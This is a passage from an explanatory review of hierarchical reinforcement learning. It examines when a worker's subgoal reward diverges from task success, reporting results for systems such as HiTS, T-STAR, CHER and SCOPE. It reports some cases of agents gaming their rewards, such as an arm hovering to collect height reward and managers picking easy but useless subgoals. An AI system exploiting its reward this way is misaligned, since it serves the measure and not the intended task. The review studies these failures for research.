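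The only damage was slower planning, because the planner could ignore the option and use single actions. A manager like HIRO's or HAC's can't choose single actions, so it would have to steer the worker around the field by setting subgoals along the way.

The option that avoided the field came from what Sutton and colleagues call a reward-respecting subtask. It keeps the task reward and adds a value for the state in which the option stops. An option that runs for $K$ steps and stops in state $S_K$ earns

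$$\sum_{j=1}^{K}\gamma^{j-1}R_j+\gamma^{K-1}z(S_K)$$

where $R_j$ is the task reward at step $j$ and $z$ is the stopping value. In this gridworld, $z$ is the estimated task value of the cell, except at the hallway, where it is a bonus weight that the designer sets. Sutton and colleagues set it to 1. If $z$ matched the estimated task value everywhere, the agent would in effect be solving the whole task again and would gain little from the extra option.

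With this reward, the best option walks around the field to the hallway in 12 steps and earns $0.99^{11}\approx 0.895$. The stopping value could also help the robot that left by the nearest door in Dietterich's maze, because a good estimate of each door's value would account for the remaining walk from that door. The two-room experiment didn't test this benefit, because there was only one hallway and all the value estimates were still zero while the option was learning.

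The size of the bonus matters. Suppose the route around the field takes 12 steps and the direct route takes 8, with steps 3 to 5 in the field. The table shows what each route would earn.

| Bonus weight | Around the field | Through the field |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.90 | −1.98 |
| 10 | 8.95 | 6.41 |
| 100 | 89.53 | 90.30 |

With a bonus of 100, arriving four steps sooner is worth more than the three penalties. Sutton and colleagues found the same pattern in their own gridworld. With a bonus weight of 100, the option took the shortest path through the field. With a weight of 10, its behaviour was in between, although planning was still fast. A weight of 0.1 made planning fastest at first but slower later. Designers who add the task reward to a worker's subgoal reward, as in FuN, face a similar choice, because the task reward hardly affects the route if the subgoal reward is too large.

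In a later experiment with four rooms, each action moved the agent in the intended direction two times out of three and otherwise in one of the other three directions. Planning was fastest with four reward-respecting options, one for each hallway, and second fastest with shortest-path options. Planning with single actions alone started slowly but ended with a slightly higher estimated value than the others. Sutton and colleagues caution that this final lead may not be significant, because they plotted the planner's estimates rather than the reward it earned.

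Shortest-path options were therefore much less of a handicap here than in the two-room gridworld, probably because the field affected fewer routes. Even the reward-respecting options mostly took the shortest path, detouring mainly around the field in the lower-left room.

Options trained purely on the task reward, using a method without subtasks called option-critic, did worst of the four kinds tested. They reliably reached the goal from the start state, but their behavior often looked random in much of the rest of the map. Sutton and colleagues attribute this to the method learning only from the states it tends to visit. Giving a worker the task reward removes its incentive to cross the field, but the worker still has to learn what to do in places it seldom visits.

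### Leaving collisions to the upper layers

Another remedy leaves the penalty out of the worker's reward and relies on the manager to choose safe subgoals. Gebauer, Dengler and Bennewitz (2021), in *Sensor-Based Navigation Using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach for a wheeled robot that has to find a pole in unfamiliar rooms or mazes, using a laser scanner that measures the distance to nearby obstacles.

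Its policy has three layers. The top layer sets a goal up to 1 metre away. The middle layer turns that goal into subgoals up to 30 centimetres away, each with a preferred speed so that the robot can slow down in narrow passages. The lowest layer sets the wheel speeds five times a second, but it can't detect a wall because it doesn't receive the laser readings.

The top and middle layers receive a large reward when the robot reaches the pole and a smaller penalty when it collides with something. The lowest layer receives a progress reward for approaching its subgoal and a larger reward for reaching it. It has no collision penalty, but a collision ends the episode, so the layer loses any further progress reward. Gebauer and colleagues expect the middle layer to learn which subgoals the lowest layer can reach safely. The short distances make this easier, since the lowest layer has little room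 to choose a bad route over 30 centimetres.

The researchers compared this system with a flat agent, which has no hierarchy, over 1,000 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the robot reached the pole in time and without a collision. The path-weighted score also gave less credit for longer routes.

| Environment | Measure | Three layers | Flat agent |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Rooms | Success rate | 0.969 | 0.664 |
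| Rooms | Path-weighted success | 0.782 | 0.573 |
| Mazes | Success rate | 0.581 | 0.342 |
| Mazes | Path-weighted success | 0.452 | 0.306 |

The trained system also reached the pole in all 15 runs on a real robot. In the mazes, however, its routes were less direct than the flat agent's. The average efficiency of successful runs, calculated by dividing the path-weighted score by the success rate, was about 78 percent for the three layers and 89 percent for the flat agent. This gap may be partly because the flat agent succeeded mainly in easier mazes.

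Gebauer and colleagues don't report collisions separately. Collisions ended at most 3.1 percent of the runs in rooms, but in the mazes 41.9 percent of runs failed, and those failures could have been collisions, timeouts or a mixture. They also didn't train a version in which the worker received the collision penalty too. Their results show that a worker without the penalty can be part of a fairly safe system, but it is still unknown whether that system is safer than one whose worker has the penalty.

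### Arriving at the wrong moment

HAC's worker receives a reward of −1 for every step before it reaches its subgoal, so it gets more reward by arriving sooner. This helps in a maze, but it can hurt performance on tasks where something else is moving.

Suppose a platform stops beside a ledge at step 20, and the manager has learned to send the robot to the edge of the ledge at the start. The half-trained worker takes 20 steps to get there, earns −19 and rolls onto the platform. After more training it takes 12 steps and earns −11, an improvement of 8. If the manager then sends the robot straight on to the next subgoal, it falls off the edge because the platform hasn't arrived.

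HAC corrects for a changing worker by replacing each missed subgoal in the manager's record with the state the worker actually reached, but this doesn't solve the problem. Gürtler and colleagues proved that the corrected records stay consistent as the worker improves if each subgoal specifies the whole state. But a robot's subgoals usually describe only the robot, because the robot can't put a ball or a platform in every position the manager might choose. Two records can then have the same starting state and subgoal but end with the platform in different places, depending on how long the worker took.

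HIRO avoids part of the problem because its manager sets a new goal after a fixed number of steps, but the worker can still reach its target too early within that interval.

HiTS, the system that Gürtler and colleagues propose, lets the manager choose when the worker should arrive as well as where. The manager sets a subgoal $g$ and a number of steps $\Delta t$, which falls by 1 at every step. The worker's reward is

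$$r_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_{t+1}\text{ counts as reaching } g \text{ and } \Delta t_{t+1}=0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The worker gets no reward for arriving early unless it is still at the subgoal when the countdown ends. In the platform example, the manager can set the edge of the ledge as the subgoal for 20 steps later, and the plan still works however fast the worker gets. The worker stays in control until the countdown ends, even if it misses the subgoal. The manager receives the task reward earned during the countdown, minus a fixed penalty for each subgoal, which discourages it from setting one at every step.

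Gürtler and colleagues proved that timed subgoals keep the manager's corrected records consistent if objects in the environment move independently of the robot. A ball in flight meets this condition, except while the racket is hitting it. They argue that such contacts are usually brief, so the manager can learn to time its subgoals to match them.

"Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals" compares HiTS with the paper's own implementation of HAC and with a flat agent on three simulated tasks designed for the paper, mostly with 30 runs per method.

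In Platforms, the agent has to set a platform moving at the right time so that it can use the platform later. HiTS succeeded in about 86 percent of attempts and HAC in about 40 percent, while the flat agent made no progress. Some HAC runs found a solution but usually lost it quickly. Allowing HAC more subgoals per attempt raised its success rate only to about 50 percent.

In Drawbridge, a ship has to pass a bridge as soon as it opens. The ship can't brake, so it must wait before unfurling its sails. The flat agent learned to unfurl them immediately. HAC got an even lower return, because its worker had become fast at reaching subgoals and its manager couldn't make it wait. More subgoals would have helped, but the manager would have had to make more decisions. HiTS learned the right timing.

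In Tennis2D, a robot arm has to hit a ball into a target area. HAC returned a small fraction of the balls at first, but its success rate fell after about 1.5 million steps. HiTS reached about 40 percent within 20 million. Gürtler and colleagues attribute HAC's decline to a worker that had become too fast. They left out five HAC runs that broke down after 10 million steps, so those runs can't explain a decline that began much earlier. Of the three tasks, this one comes closest to directly showing the worker improving while task performance gets worse, although the published curves show task success and not the worker's reward.

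Besides using a different worker reward, HiTS gives its manager the task reward, while HAC gives its manager a reward for reaching the goal. The two systems also return control to the manager at different times. HiTS did better than HAC on two of three existing tasks with no moving obstacles, so timing may not account for its whole advantage.

Adding time to the subgoal isn't enough. Gürtler and colleagues gave HAC subgoals that included an arrival time but left its reward formula and rules unchanged. On Platforms, this version did worse than ordinary HAC. If the worker missed the arrival time, it kept pursuing a subgoal it could no longer reach until it ran out of steps, which disrupted the timing of everything afterwards.

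A worker can also finish a subgoal that is no longer useful. If a random slip carries a robot into another corridor, a different subgoal may be better, but a manager that has to wait for the worker to finish can't switch to it. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) calculates the resulting loss in a gridworld where every step gives a reward of −1. The table gives the expected return for two managers under two rules.

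| Manager's training | Must wait for the subtask to end | Can switch at every step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained to wait | −12 | −11 |
| Trained to switch | −14 | −8 |

Allowing the first manager to switch saves one step on average, and training it to switch saves three more. Most of the loss in this example therefore comes from what the manager learned while it had to wait. Liu and Jing proved that in a two-level hierarchy with a fixed worker policy, permission to switch never lowers the return of a manager that was optimal under its old rule. In deeper hierarchies, it can lower the return because the layers in between may optimize different rewards.

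In HiTS, by contrast, the manager has to wait for each countdown to end, so it can respond faster only by setting shorter ones. In Tennis2D it learned to do this, using more subgoals around the moment when the racket met the ball.

### Leaving the next subtask impossible

Suppose a robot arm attaches one leg to a table and knocks the other three across the floor. The first worker has completed its subtask and earned full reward, but the next worker starts from a situation it has never seen.

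Klissarov and colleagues describe a common view of skills as funnels, each of which takes many starting states to a small set of end states. A chain of skills works if each skill ends in states from which the next can start. An ordinary subgoal reward doesn't ensure this, because it doesn't depend on where the next skill can start.

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization*, tested the problem with a simulated robot arm that had to attach four legs to a table or assemble a chair in four stages. The subtasks came in a fixed order, so no learned manager could compensate for a worker that left a bad state for the next subtask. The arm returned to its starting pose after each subtask, so any problem carried over was mainly in how the furniture parts were left.

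An earlier remedy, policy sequencing, gives each worker extra training from the states where the previous one finishes. Lee and colleagues argue that this can make learning harder for later workers, because a worker that learns to start from more varied states may also finish in more varied states, which the next worker must then learn to handle.

Their own method, T-STAR, also changes how each worker finishes. A neural network $D^{i+1}$ learns to distinguish states from which subtask $i+1$ has succeeded from states in which subtask $i$ tends to end. The worker on subtask $i$ then earns

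$$R^i=\lambda_1R^i_{\text{env}}+\lambda_2R^i_{\text{demo}}+\lambda_3\,\mathbb{1}[\text{subtask } i\text{ is complete}]\,D^{i+1}(s_{t+1})$$

The first term is the reward for the subtask, the second rewards the worker for resembling recorded demonstrations, and the $\lambda$ values are weights. The last term is a bonus for finishing in a state that suits the next worker. Its role is similar to that of Sutton and colleagues' stopping value, but it depends on whether the next subtask has succeeded from similar states rather than on future task reward.

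Both methods started from workers with the same amount of earlier training and then trained for another 100 million steps. The table gives averages over five runs. Progress is the share of the four subtasks completed.

| Task | Measure | Policy sequencing | T-STAR |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Table | Complete assemblies | 59% | 87% |
| Table | Progress | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Chair | Complete assemblies | 0% | 56% |
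| Chair | Progress | 0.77 | 0.89 |

The chair results fit the explanation well. With policy sequencing, the robot learned the first three subtasks but never the last, because the third left the parts in too many different arrangements. Lee and colleagues plotted 300 end states of the third subtask at several points in training. These states spread out with policy sequencing and drew closer together with T-STAR. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, because they put average progress above 0.75, which is impossible if the robot never completes a chair.

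The table results are weaker evidence for this kind of failure than the chair results. If both measures come from the same attempts, the failed attempts under policy sequencing averaged only about 0.1 progress, or less than half a leg. Most of these failures would then have happened on the first leg, when no earlier subtask could have left the parts in a bad state.

In 2025, researchers were still working on two ways to align consecutive skills, which *BOSS* (2025) describes as alternatives. One widens the range of states the next skill can start from, and the other constrains the states the previous skill ends in. *LodeStar* (2025) calls the problem a "hand-off" failure and says existing remedies typically need a lot of practice, annotated demonstrations or heavy computation.

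In a more recent test, poor handoffs between skills caused few of the failures. In *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026) trained a simulated arm to reach for a cube, grasp it and lift it. Each skill after the first started its training from successful end states of the previous skill. The table compares each skill's success rate when tested alone with its success rate in the full chain, counting only runs in which the earlier skills succeeded.

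| Skill | Alone | In the chain |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reach | 0.978 | 0.956 |
| Grasp | 0.940 | 0.912 |
| Lift | 0.987 | 0.985 |

Reach comes first, so no earlier skill can have caused its drop of 0.022. The drop for Grasp is only slightly larger, so there is little sign of a handoff problem. The chain still failed in 14 percent of attempts, because the failure rates of the three skills add up. These results don't show that handoffs are harmless in general, since Nouri and colleagues had trained the skills to fit together and didn't test a version without that training.

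A flat agent had a higher average success rate than the chain (0.914 compared with 0.858). One of the flat agent's 15 runs never succeeded, so the other 14 averaged about 0.98. The flat agent needed more training and had a different reward, but dividing this task into subgoals didn't improve the final success rate.

Nouri and colleagues then added a fourth skill, placing the cube on top of another. While the cube is at least 2.5 centimetres to one side of its target, the reward is highest when the arm holds it 5 centimetres above its final height. That height falls as the cube moves into line with the target. This keeps the arm from sliding the cube in sideways and knocking the other one away. The arm completed the whole stacking task in 71.6 percent of attempts. Only one of the 63 failures at the placing stage involved moving the other cube, but Nouri and colleagues did not compare this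 reward with a simpler one.

They also had to change an earlier reward that depended on the cube's height at each step. The arm hovered partway up and collected reward without finishing the lift, like the robot in the earlier calculations. Rewarding only new maximum heights fixed this.

Another way to protect the next skill is to check the previous skill's result first. *BrickCraft* (2026) does this for robots that build with interlocking bricks, comparing the structure after each assembly step with an image of how it should look. A worker can't pass this check just by completing its movement. In the two-armed version, *BrickCraft-Duo* (2026), three structures had success rates of 4/5, 4/5 and 3/5 after extra training on their weak skills, even though completion rates were above 95 percent. A single bad step can ruin the whole structure, so the rate of completed tasks can be much lower than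 the rate of completed steps.

When there is a manager, it can learn to avoid subgoals that risk irreversible mistakes. *S3* tests this in Ant Push and Ant Fall, where pushing the block the wrong way can put the target permanently out of reach. A neural network predicts where the worker will end up after ten steps, and the manager gets more reward for subgoals with a narrow range of predicted outcomes. The table gives success rates after 5 million training steps, averaged over five runs, with standard errors. HRAC, a related system, restricts the manager to subgoals close enough for the worker to reach.

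| System | Ant Fall | Ant Push | Ant Maze |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *S3* | 0.374 ± 0.054 | 0.186 ± 0.107 | 0.827 ± 0.024 |
| HIRO | 0.059 ± 0.059 | 0.134 ± 0.101 | 0.790 ± 0.067 |
| HRAC | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.180 ± 0.180 | 0.832 ± 0.039 |

Only Ant Fall shows a clear improvement. HRAC's success rate on Ant Push equals its standard error, which means that only one of its five runs ever succeeded, and that run did so about 90 percent of the time. HIRO did far better on Ant Fall and Ant Push in its original paper, where Nachum and colleagues trained it for twice as long and used the best policy from each run.

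The manager's extra reward depends on how predictable the outcome is, and a predictable outcome can still be harmful. For example, a worker that pushes the block the wrong way every time is perfectly predictable. The manager then has to learn from the task reward that the subgoal is bad.

### How common these failures are

Sutton and colleagues put their field on the shortest route to the hallway, and Gürtler and colleagues designed three tasks in which success depends on timing. Experiments like these can show that a worker reward causes a failure and that a remedy works when the failure occurs, but not how often it occurs in other tasks, because the researchers built the conditions for it into these ones.

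Suppose a fast worker ruins half of all attempts at tasks where timing matters. If timing matters in 5 of 100 tasks, the worker ruins an average of 2.5 percent of attempts across all 100. If it matters in 50, the average is 25 percent. An experiment on one timing task can help estimate how often the worker ruins such tasks, but not how common they are.

Gürtler and colleagues argue that moving things outside the agent's control are "the rule rather than the exception" in real environments, and give cars in traffic and people working alongside robots as examples. This is plausible, but they didn't count such cases. A moving object also harms a plan only if the robot's arrival time affects the result.

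Tasks that researchers designed for other purposes are better evidence, and their results are mixed. In one where a robot uses a cup to catch a ball on a string, HAC's results varied much more between runs than those of HiTS, which suggests that timing problems also occur outside specially built tasks. In Ant Maze, where there is no block to push the wrong way, *S3* did about as well as the systems without its extra reward. Even these tasks aren't a random sample, since researchers tend to choose benchmarks on which methods differ.

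Simulations can also make harm look rarer than it is. A simulated robot can scrape along a wall without penalty unless the designer adds one, whereas a real robot may damage itself or the wall. Tests on real robots avoid this problem but are usually small. Gebauer and colleagues recorded 15 successes in 15 runs, all in the same test area, which is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 18 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

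To get a useful estimate of how often workers reach their subgoals but fail the task, researchers would need a broad set of tasks that were not chosen to show this failure. For each attempt, they would have to record separately whether the worker reached its subgoals and whether the task succeeded.

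## Training runs that measure worker success and task success separately

If a study reports only task success, readers can't tell whether the failures came from missed subgoals or from subgoals that the worker met. If it reports only the worker's reward, they can't tell whether meeting subgoals helped. Even both success rates together may leave the answer open. Suppose two robots, A and B, each make 100 attempts at reaching the charger. Each robot meets all its subgoals in 80 attempts and docks in 60, but the attempts divide differently:

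| | Task succeeded | Task failed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Subgoals met | A: 60, B: 40 | A: 20, B: 40 |
| Subgoals missed | A: 0, B: 20 | A: 20, B: 0 |

Half of robot A's failures follow a missed subgoal, so a more reliable worker might help. All of robot B's failures happen after the worker has done everything the manager asked. In general, if a share $p$ of attempts meet their subgoals and a share $q$ succeed at the task, the share $x$ that meet their subgoals and still fail satisfies

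$$\max(0,\,p-q)\le x\le \min(p,\,1-q)$$

For both robots this range runs from 20 to 40 percent. Only a count of attempts by both outcomes can narrow it further.

The top right cell also mixes two problems. The manager may have chosen a bad subgoal, such as sending the robot to the broom cupboard, or the worker may have reached a sensible subgoal in a harmful way. To separate them, researchers could give the same subgoals to a second worker that also receives the task reward, and check whether task success improves.

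### Rewarding the manager for the worker's success

Kreidieh and colleagues measured both returns while they changed how much the manager cared about the worker's. Their method, Cooperative HiErarchical RL or CHER, addresses a problem early in training, when the manager can't tell whether a subgoal did badly because it was a poor choice or because the worker couldn't reach it. CHER gives the manager the objective

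$$\eta_m'=\eta_m+\lambda\,\eta_w$$

where $\eta_m$ is the expected task return, $\eta_w$ is the worker's expected return and $\lambda$ is a weight that the designer sets. The worker's own reward stays the same. During training, the method calculates how a small change in the subgoal would change the worker's return, and adjusts the manager accordingly.

In Ant Gather, where the four-legged robot collects apples and avoids bombs, small values of the weight $\lambda$ raised the worker's return but did not noticeably change the task return. A moderate weight slowed progress at first but eventually gave much better results. With $\lambda=0.01$, the best task return was 4.10 ± 0.18 over ten runs, compared with 3.04 ± 0.54 for an ordinary hierarchy with $\lambda=0$. Larger weights slowed learning or stopped it completely.

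The method also helped in other tasks. On a simulated single-lane highway with some automated cars and a reward that favours high speeds and gentle acceleration, the best return rose from 3,852 ± 200 to 4,546 ± 431. In Ant Maze, CHER did about as well as the ordinary hierarchy on the easiest target and learned the harder ones several hundred thousand steps sooner. In the football task, CHER needed half as many steps as HIRO.

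Kreidieh and colleagues report that the task return and the worker's return improved together in all these tasks. This counts against the idea that meeting subgoals generally harms the task. If meeting them did harm it, a manager that made its subgoals easier to meet should have earned less task reward.

However, the graph they cite for this finding covers only Ant Gather. The experiment also changed the manager's incentives, and a manager can raise the worker's return by choosing easier subgoals. In the earlier doorway example, a robot that walks to a subgoal 5 steps away earns −10, and one that walks to a subgoal 2 steps away earns −1, though it walks equally well in both cases. The result therefore shows that choosing subgoals that suit the worker's abilities can improve task performance. The experiment doesn't test whether a worker that gets better at a fixed subgoal, like the one that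 swung the tennis racket too early, eventually harms task performance.

A manager trained only to maximize the worker's return could set the robot's current position as the subgoal. The worker would then earn the maximum reward, 0, by standing still. This probably isn't what happened in the runs with large weights, because those weights didn't raise the worker's return much above its level at the best weight. Kreidieh and colleagues think the signal from the worker had become too strong for the manager to learn well.

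They also found that the worker's behaviour changed less between updates under CHER. This could explain part of the improvement, since the manager's experience of what each subgoal achieves would stay accurate for longer.

### How the tolerance affects the measurement

Unlike a worker's return under a distance reward, its subgoal success rate depends on a tolerance, the maximum distance from the subgoal that counts as success. Suppose a robot makes ten attempts at a subgoal and finishes 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 and 2 metres away. The same attempts give a success rate of 20 percent with a tolerance of 0.25 metres and 70 percent with a tolerance of 1 metre.

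When the worker has a goal-reached reward, the tolerance also affects what it learns. If the tolerance is too narrow, an untrained worker almost never gets the reward. If it is too wide, the worker can get full reward for imprecise movements, so the reward doesn't train it to make them more precise.

Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues (2024) tested both problems with HAC and HiTS in *Subgoal Reachability in Goal Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They used the timing tasks described earlier, Drawbridge and Platforms, as well as Pendulum, where the agent swings a pendulum upright, and UR5Reacher, where it moves a robot arm to a given position. They multiplied the original tolerances by factors from 0.25 to 4. The table gives average task success in percent over the last tenth of training.

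| Task | System | ×0.25 | ×0.5 | ×1 | ×2 | ×4 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drawbridge | HAC | 97.5 | 60.1 | 10.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Drawbridge | HiTS | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Pendulum | HAC | 47.3 | 73.3 | 66.0 | 77.1 | 64.9 |
| Pendulum | HiTS | 81.2 | 91.7 | 90.2 | 84.6 | 70.8 |
| Platforms | HAC | 37.0 | 27.6 | 43.5 | 6.0 | 0.3 |
| Platforms | HiTS | 66.8 | 75.8 | 85.7 | 66.7 | 14.3 |
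| UR5Reacher | HAC | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 90.1 |
| UR5Reacher | HiTS | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 93.1 |

Quadrupling the tolerance made subgoals easier to satisfy but lowered task success in seven of the eight rows, though only slightly for HAC on Pendulum. Narrowing it to a quarter lowered task success on Pendulum and Platforms. But on Drawbridge, HAC almost always succeeded with the narrower tolerance and no other change, which complicates the earlier explanation that HAC fails there because its worker gets too fast. Perhaps the stricter subgoals slowed the worker down or gave the manager better control over it.

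Some of these averages are unreliable. On Platforms, HiTS scored 85.7 ± 35.0 at the original tolerance and 14.3 ± 35.0 at the quadrupled tolerance. Six successful runs out of seven and one out of seven would give exactly these figures, but Bortkiewicz and colleagues state that they used five runs. Whatever the number of runs, the large spread means that some learned the task while others almost completely failed.

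Their remedy, Adaptive Subgoal Required Distance, sets the tolerance from the worker's recent performance. After each subgoal, the system stores how far the worker finished from it in each coordinate. The tolerance for coordinate $j$ is then

$$\epsilon_j=Q_q\left(\{|d_j|\}\right)$$

where $d_j$ is the remaining distance in that coordinate and $Q_q$ is the value that a fraction $q$ of the last 1,000 distances fall below. With $q=0.25$, the worker has to match its best quarter of recent results. The tolerance shrinks as the worker gets more precise.

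The method helped most when the starting tolerance was badly wrong. At four times the original tolerance, it raised HAC's success on Drawbridge from 0.4 to 92.6 percent with $q=0.1$, and HiTS's success on Platforms from 14.3 to 93.9 percent with $q=0.5$.

At the original tolerances, the benefit was smaller than the headline result. Bortkiewicz and colleagues count higher results in seven of eight combinations of task and system, using the best of three values of $q$ for each combination. However, two of the seven are ties, and three are gains of less than 2 percentage points. HAC had the two large gains, from 10.8 to 98.5 percent on Drawbridge and from 66 to 80 percent on Pendulum.

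An adaptive tolerance makes the subgoal success rate almost useless for measuring skill. If a subgoal has one coordinate and $q=0.25$, about a quarter of recent attempts count as successes whether the worker is a beginner or an expert. With three independent coordinates, the rate is about $0.25^3$, or 1.6 percent. The distances to the subgoals are more informative. Bortkiewicz and colleagues plotted them for Platforms, and both systems finished closer to their subgoals on average with the adaptive tolerance.

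On the same task, HiTS's success rate at the original starting tolerance fell from 85.7 percent to between 61.6 and 75.7 percent, depending on $q$. This is only weak evidence that the worker improved while task success fell, because the runs varied widely and the distances may come from a different setting. When the system used only the last 50 distances, HiTS succeeded in 99.3 percent of attempts.

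Bortkiewicz and colleagues also describe a failure that belongs in the top right cell. HAC and HiTS penalise the manager for setting subgoals the worker can't reach. If this penalty outweighs the occasional reward for completing the task, the manager learns to set easy subgoals that bring the task no closer. The researchers call this a frequent cause of failure but don't give a rate.

### Crediting the manager only when the worker arrives

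In *Strict Subgoal Execution* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the manager keeps the task reward collected on the way to a subgoal only if the robot reaches that subgoal. Otherwise, the manager gets nothing for that choice and the episode ends. The system plans a path of waypoints to each subgoal, and the worker gets a goal-reached reward for each waypoint. The system also stores a second record that credits the manager for the last waypoint the robot reached, as though that had been the subgoal.

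In the hardest ant task that Hwang and colleagues tested, the robot has to collect two keys in order and then reach a goal. Their full system learned to do this with only three subgoals. It didn't learn the task at all when they replaced the strict rule with hindsight like HAC's, and it also failed with an ordinary record of experience. Reliable subgoals therefore mattered a great deal for this manager, though the published curves show only task success.

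The strict rule leaves almost no attempts in the bottom left cell during training, because an attempt that misses a subgoal ends before it can succeed. The rule has less effect on the top right cell, because a worker that reaches a subgoal by a damaging route still satisfies it. The manager then loses reward only if the task reward reflects the damage, and in these tasks the environment rewards the robot only for reaching keys and goals.

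The planner counts failed attempts in each region of the map and penalizes paths through regions where the robot often gets stuck. In a maze with a narrow passage, this moved the robot's path away from the wall. The system must therefore record missed subgoals during training, so the subgoal success rate would be easy to publish.

The experiment also shows that using different tolerances for subgoals and tasks can distort the table. In the ant mazes, the robot has to come within 0.5 units of a subgoal to reach it, but only within 5 units of the goal to complete the task. If the manager sets the goal as the subgoal and the robot stops 2 units away, the robot has missed the subgoal but completed the task. Hwang and colleagues found that performance was stable as long as the subgoal tolerance was smaller than the task tolerance, though a subgoal tolerance of 0.1 made the longer tasks harder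 to learn.

### Subgoal success beside task success

*SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) reports both the worker's success rate and the task success rate for a manager and a worker in TextCraft, a text-only game based on crafting in Minecraft. A language model writes a program that divides recorded games into subgoals. The worker learns to complete these subgoals in as few steps as possible, and the manager then learns to choose subgoals that lead to the final item.

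When Lu and colleagues tested workers from different stages of training, higher subgoal success reliably brought higher task success, and the task gained more as the workers got better. They compare this to multiplying probabilities. If a task needs $n$ subgoals and the worker completes each independently with probability $p$, the whole task succeeds with probability

$$P=p^n$$

With five subgoals, raising the worker's success rate per subgoal, $p$, from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the task success rate, $P$, from 0.33 to 0.59. A large gap between the two rates is therefore normal for long tasks, even when every completed subgoal helps.

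Another experiment replaced item names in the subgoals with the names of other items, so the subgoals no longer matched what the task needed. With a quarter of the names changed, subgoal success was 29% and task success was 9%. With all of them changed, the rates were 5% and 2%. Agents with these misleading subgoals did worse at the task than an agent with no subgoals, which succeeded 28% of the time.

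In this experiment, the worker could have met useless subgoals in many attempts, but it rarely did. The gap between 0.29 and 0.09 is also roughly what a task with two subgoals would produce, since $0.29^2$ is about 0.08. The figures don't show how often a completed subgoal damaged the task.

Lu and colleagues describe one way a worker can satisfy its subgoals without serving the task. The worker sometimes collects irrelevant items or too many of the right ones. This leaves it with an inventory unlike those it saw in training, and later subgoals tend to fail. In the version with handwritten subgoals, the worker needs to hold at least the requested items, so extra items don't count against it.

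The manager can recover from some of these failures. The worker completed 24 percent of tasks with a fixed sequence of handwritten subgoals and 58 percent with a trained manager that could propose easier alternatives. Some of the extra successes probably belong in the bottom left cell, because the worker missed a subgoal and the manager found another way.

*Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a subgoal success rate of 0.5 as a training threshold. It reports that a lower threshold undermines later subgoals that depend on earlier ones, while a higher one slows training. At a success rate of exactly 0.5, a chain of three independent subgoals would succeed only one time in eight, so if designers accept unreliable subgoals, the task success rate will probably be much lower than the subgoal success rate.

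Two papers from 2026 score intermediate steps and whole tasks separately, although neither isolates the effect of a worker reward. *LOLPlay* tests visual agents in the video game League of Legends, and its subgoals are the benchmark's checks on the agent's progress. On tasks about developing a character, agents passed 55.5 percent of the checks and completed 23.5 percent of the tasks. On tasks about staying healthy or alive, they passed 27 percent of the checks and completed none of the tasks.

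Much of this gap comes from the scoring, because an agent fails a task in *LOLPlay* if it misses one required check or breaks a timing rule. The checks also differ greatly in difficulty. Agents passed 25 of 36 checks for learning abilities but none of the 45 for killing an opponent. An agent can pass some checks without making any progress, because they only require it to preserve a condition, such as leaving an ability unlearned.

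*HeLM* (2026) compares two scores for robot manipulation. The first gives credit for completed subtasks. The second counts a trial only if the robot completes every required subtask in the right order and then stops correctly. The *HeLM* system scored 85.7 percent on the first and 81.3 percent on the second. A rival system, Keyframe-HLP, scored 72.9 percent on the first but 29.3 percent on the second, often because it didn't stop correctly.

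A trial in which the robot finishes every subtask and then carries on belongs in the top right cell. But the 43.6-point drop also includes trials in which Keyframe-HLP completed only some subtasks, so the number that belong in that cell is unknown. *HeLM* lost only 4.4 points on the same tasks, so the gap can be small.

### Which cells the studies fill

None of these studies reports enough to fill the table, and neither do two others that might seem relevant. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Johnson and Weitzenfeld, 2025) varies how often a simulated robot switches between learned skills, and reports path length, training time and the length of each skill. In the main version, a subgoal is the place where a skill ends, so the robot can't miss one.

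When they set the subgoals by hand, making skills end at the doorways of a four-room maze, the robot's path averaged 43.4 steps, compared with 32.4 when the system chose where skills should end. Training with the doorway subgoals also took about twice as long. Sensible-looking subgoals can therefore make a task less efficient, but the skills were trained on the task reward, so the extra steps aren't evidence of a worker exploiting a subgoal reward.

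*JHiMA-WebRL* (Mondal and Wang, 2026) describes a system for operating websites in which a planner divides each job into written subtasks and a second model carries them out. After an initial stage of learning from examples, both models receive reward only if the whole job succeeds, which removes the incentive to finish subtasks without serving the job. The system completed 37.2 percent of test jobs, compared with 24 percent for a larger single model trained on the same jobs. Because the second model isn't rewarded for subtasks alone, the results can't show how often a worker that was would finish its subtasks while the job failed.

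The evidence for each cell is therefore mostly indirect. The top left cell clearly contains many attempts, since several of these systems usually succeed. The top right cell contains the easy but useless subgoals that Bortkiewicz and colleagues describe, and probably many of Keyframe-HLP's failures to stop. SCOPE's weaker workers provide examples for the bottom right cell, and its adaptable manager provides examples for the bottom left. No study reports how many attempts fall in each of the four cells.

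Many systems already record the information needed to produce these counts. For each attempt, researchers would need to save the subgoals, the worker's distance from each subgoal when the time allowed for it ran out, and whether the task succeeded. Other researchers could then use the distances to apply a different tolerance and check whether the attempts in the top right cell stayed there.

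## Reported cases from single-level agents and physical robots

Most documented reward exploits come from agents with a single policy and no manager. A designer writes the reward, often for heading towards a place, getting an object to a measured position or passing a checkpoint. Worker rewards have the same form, so these cases are relevant to hierarchies too. They also show that ordinary training finds such behaviour, which hand calculations can't show.

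### Riding in circles

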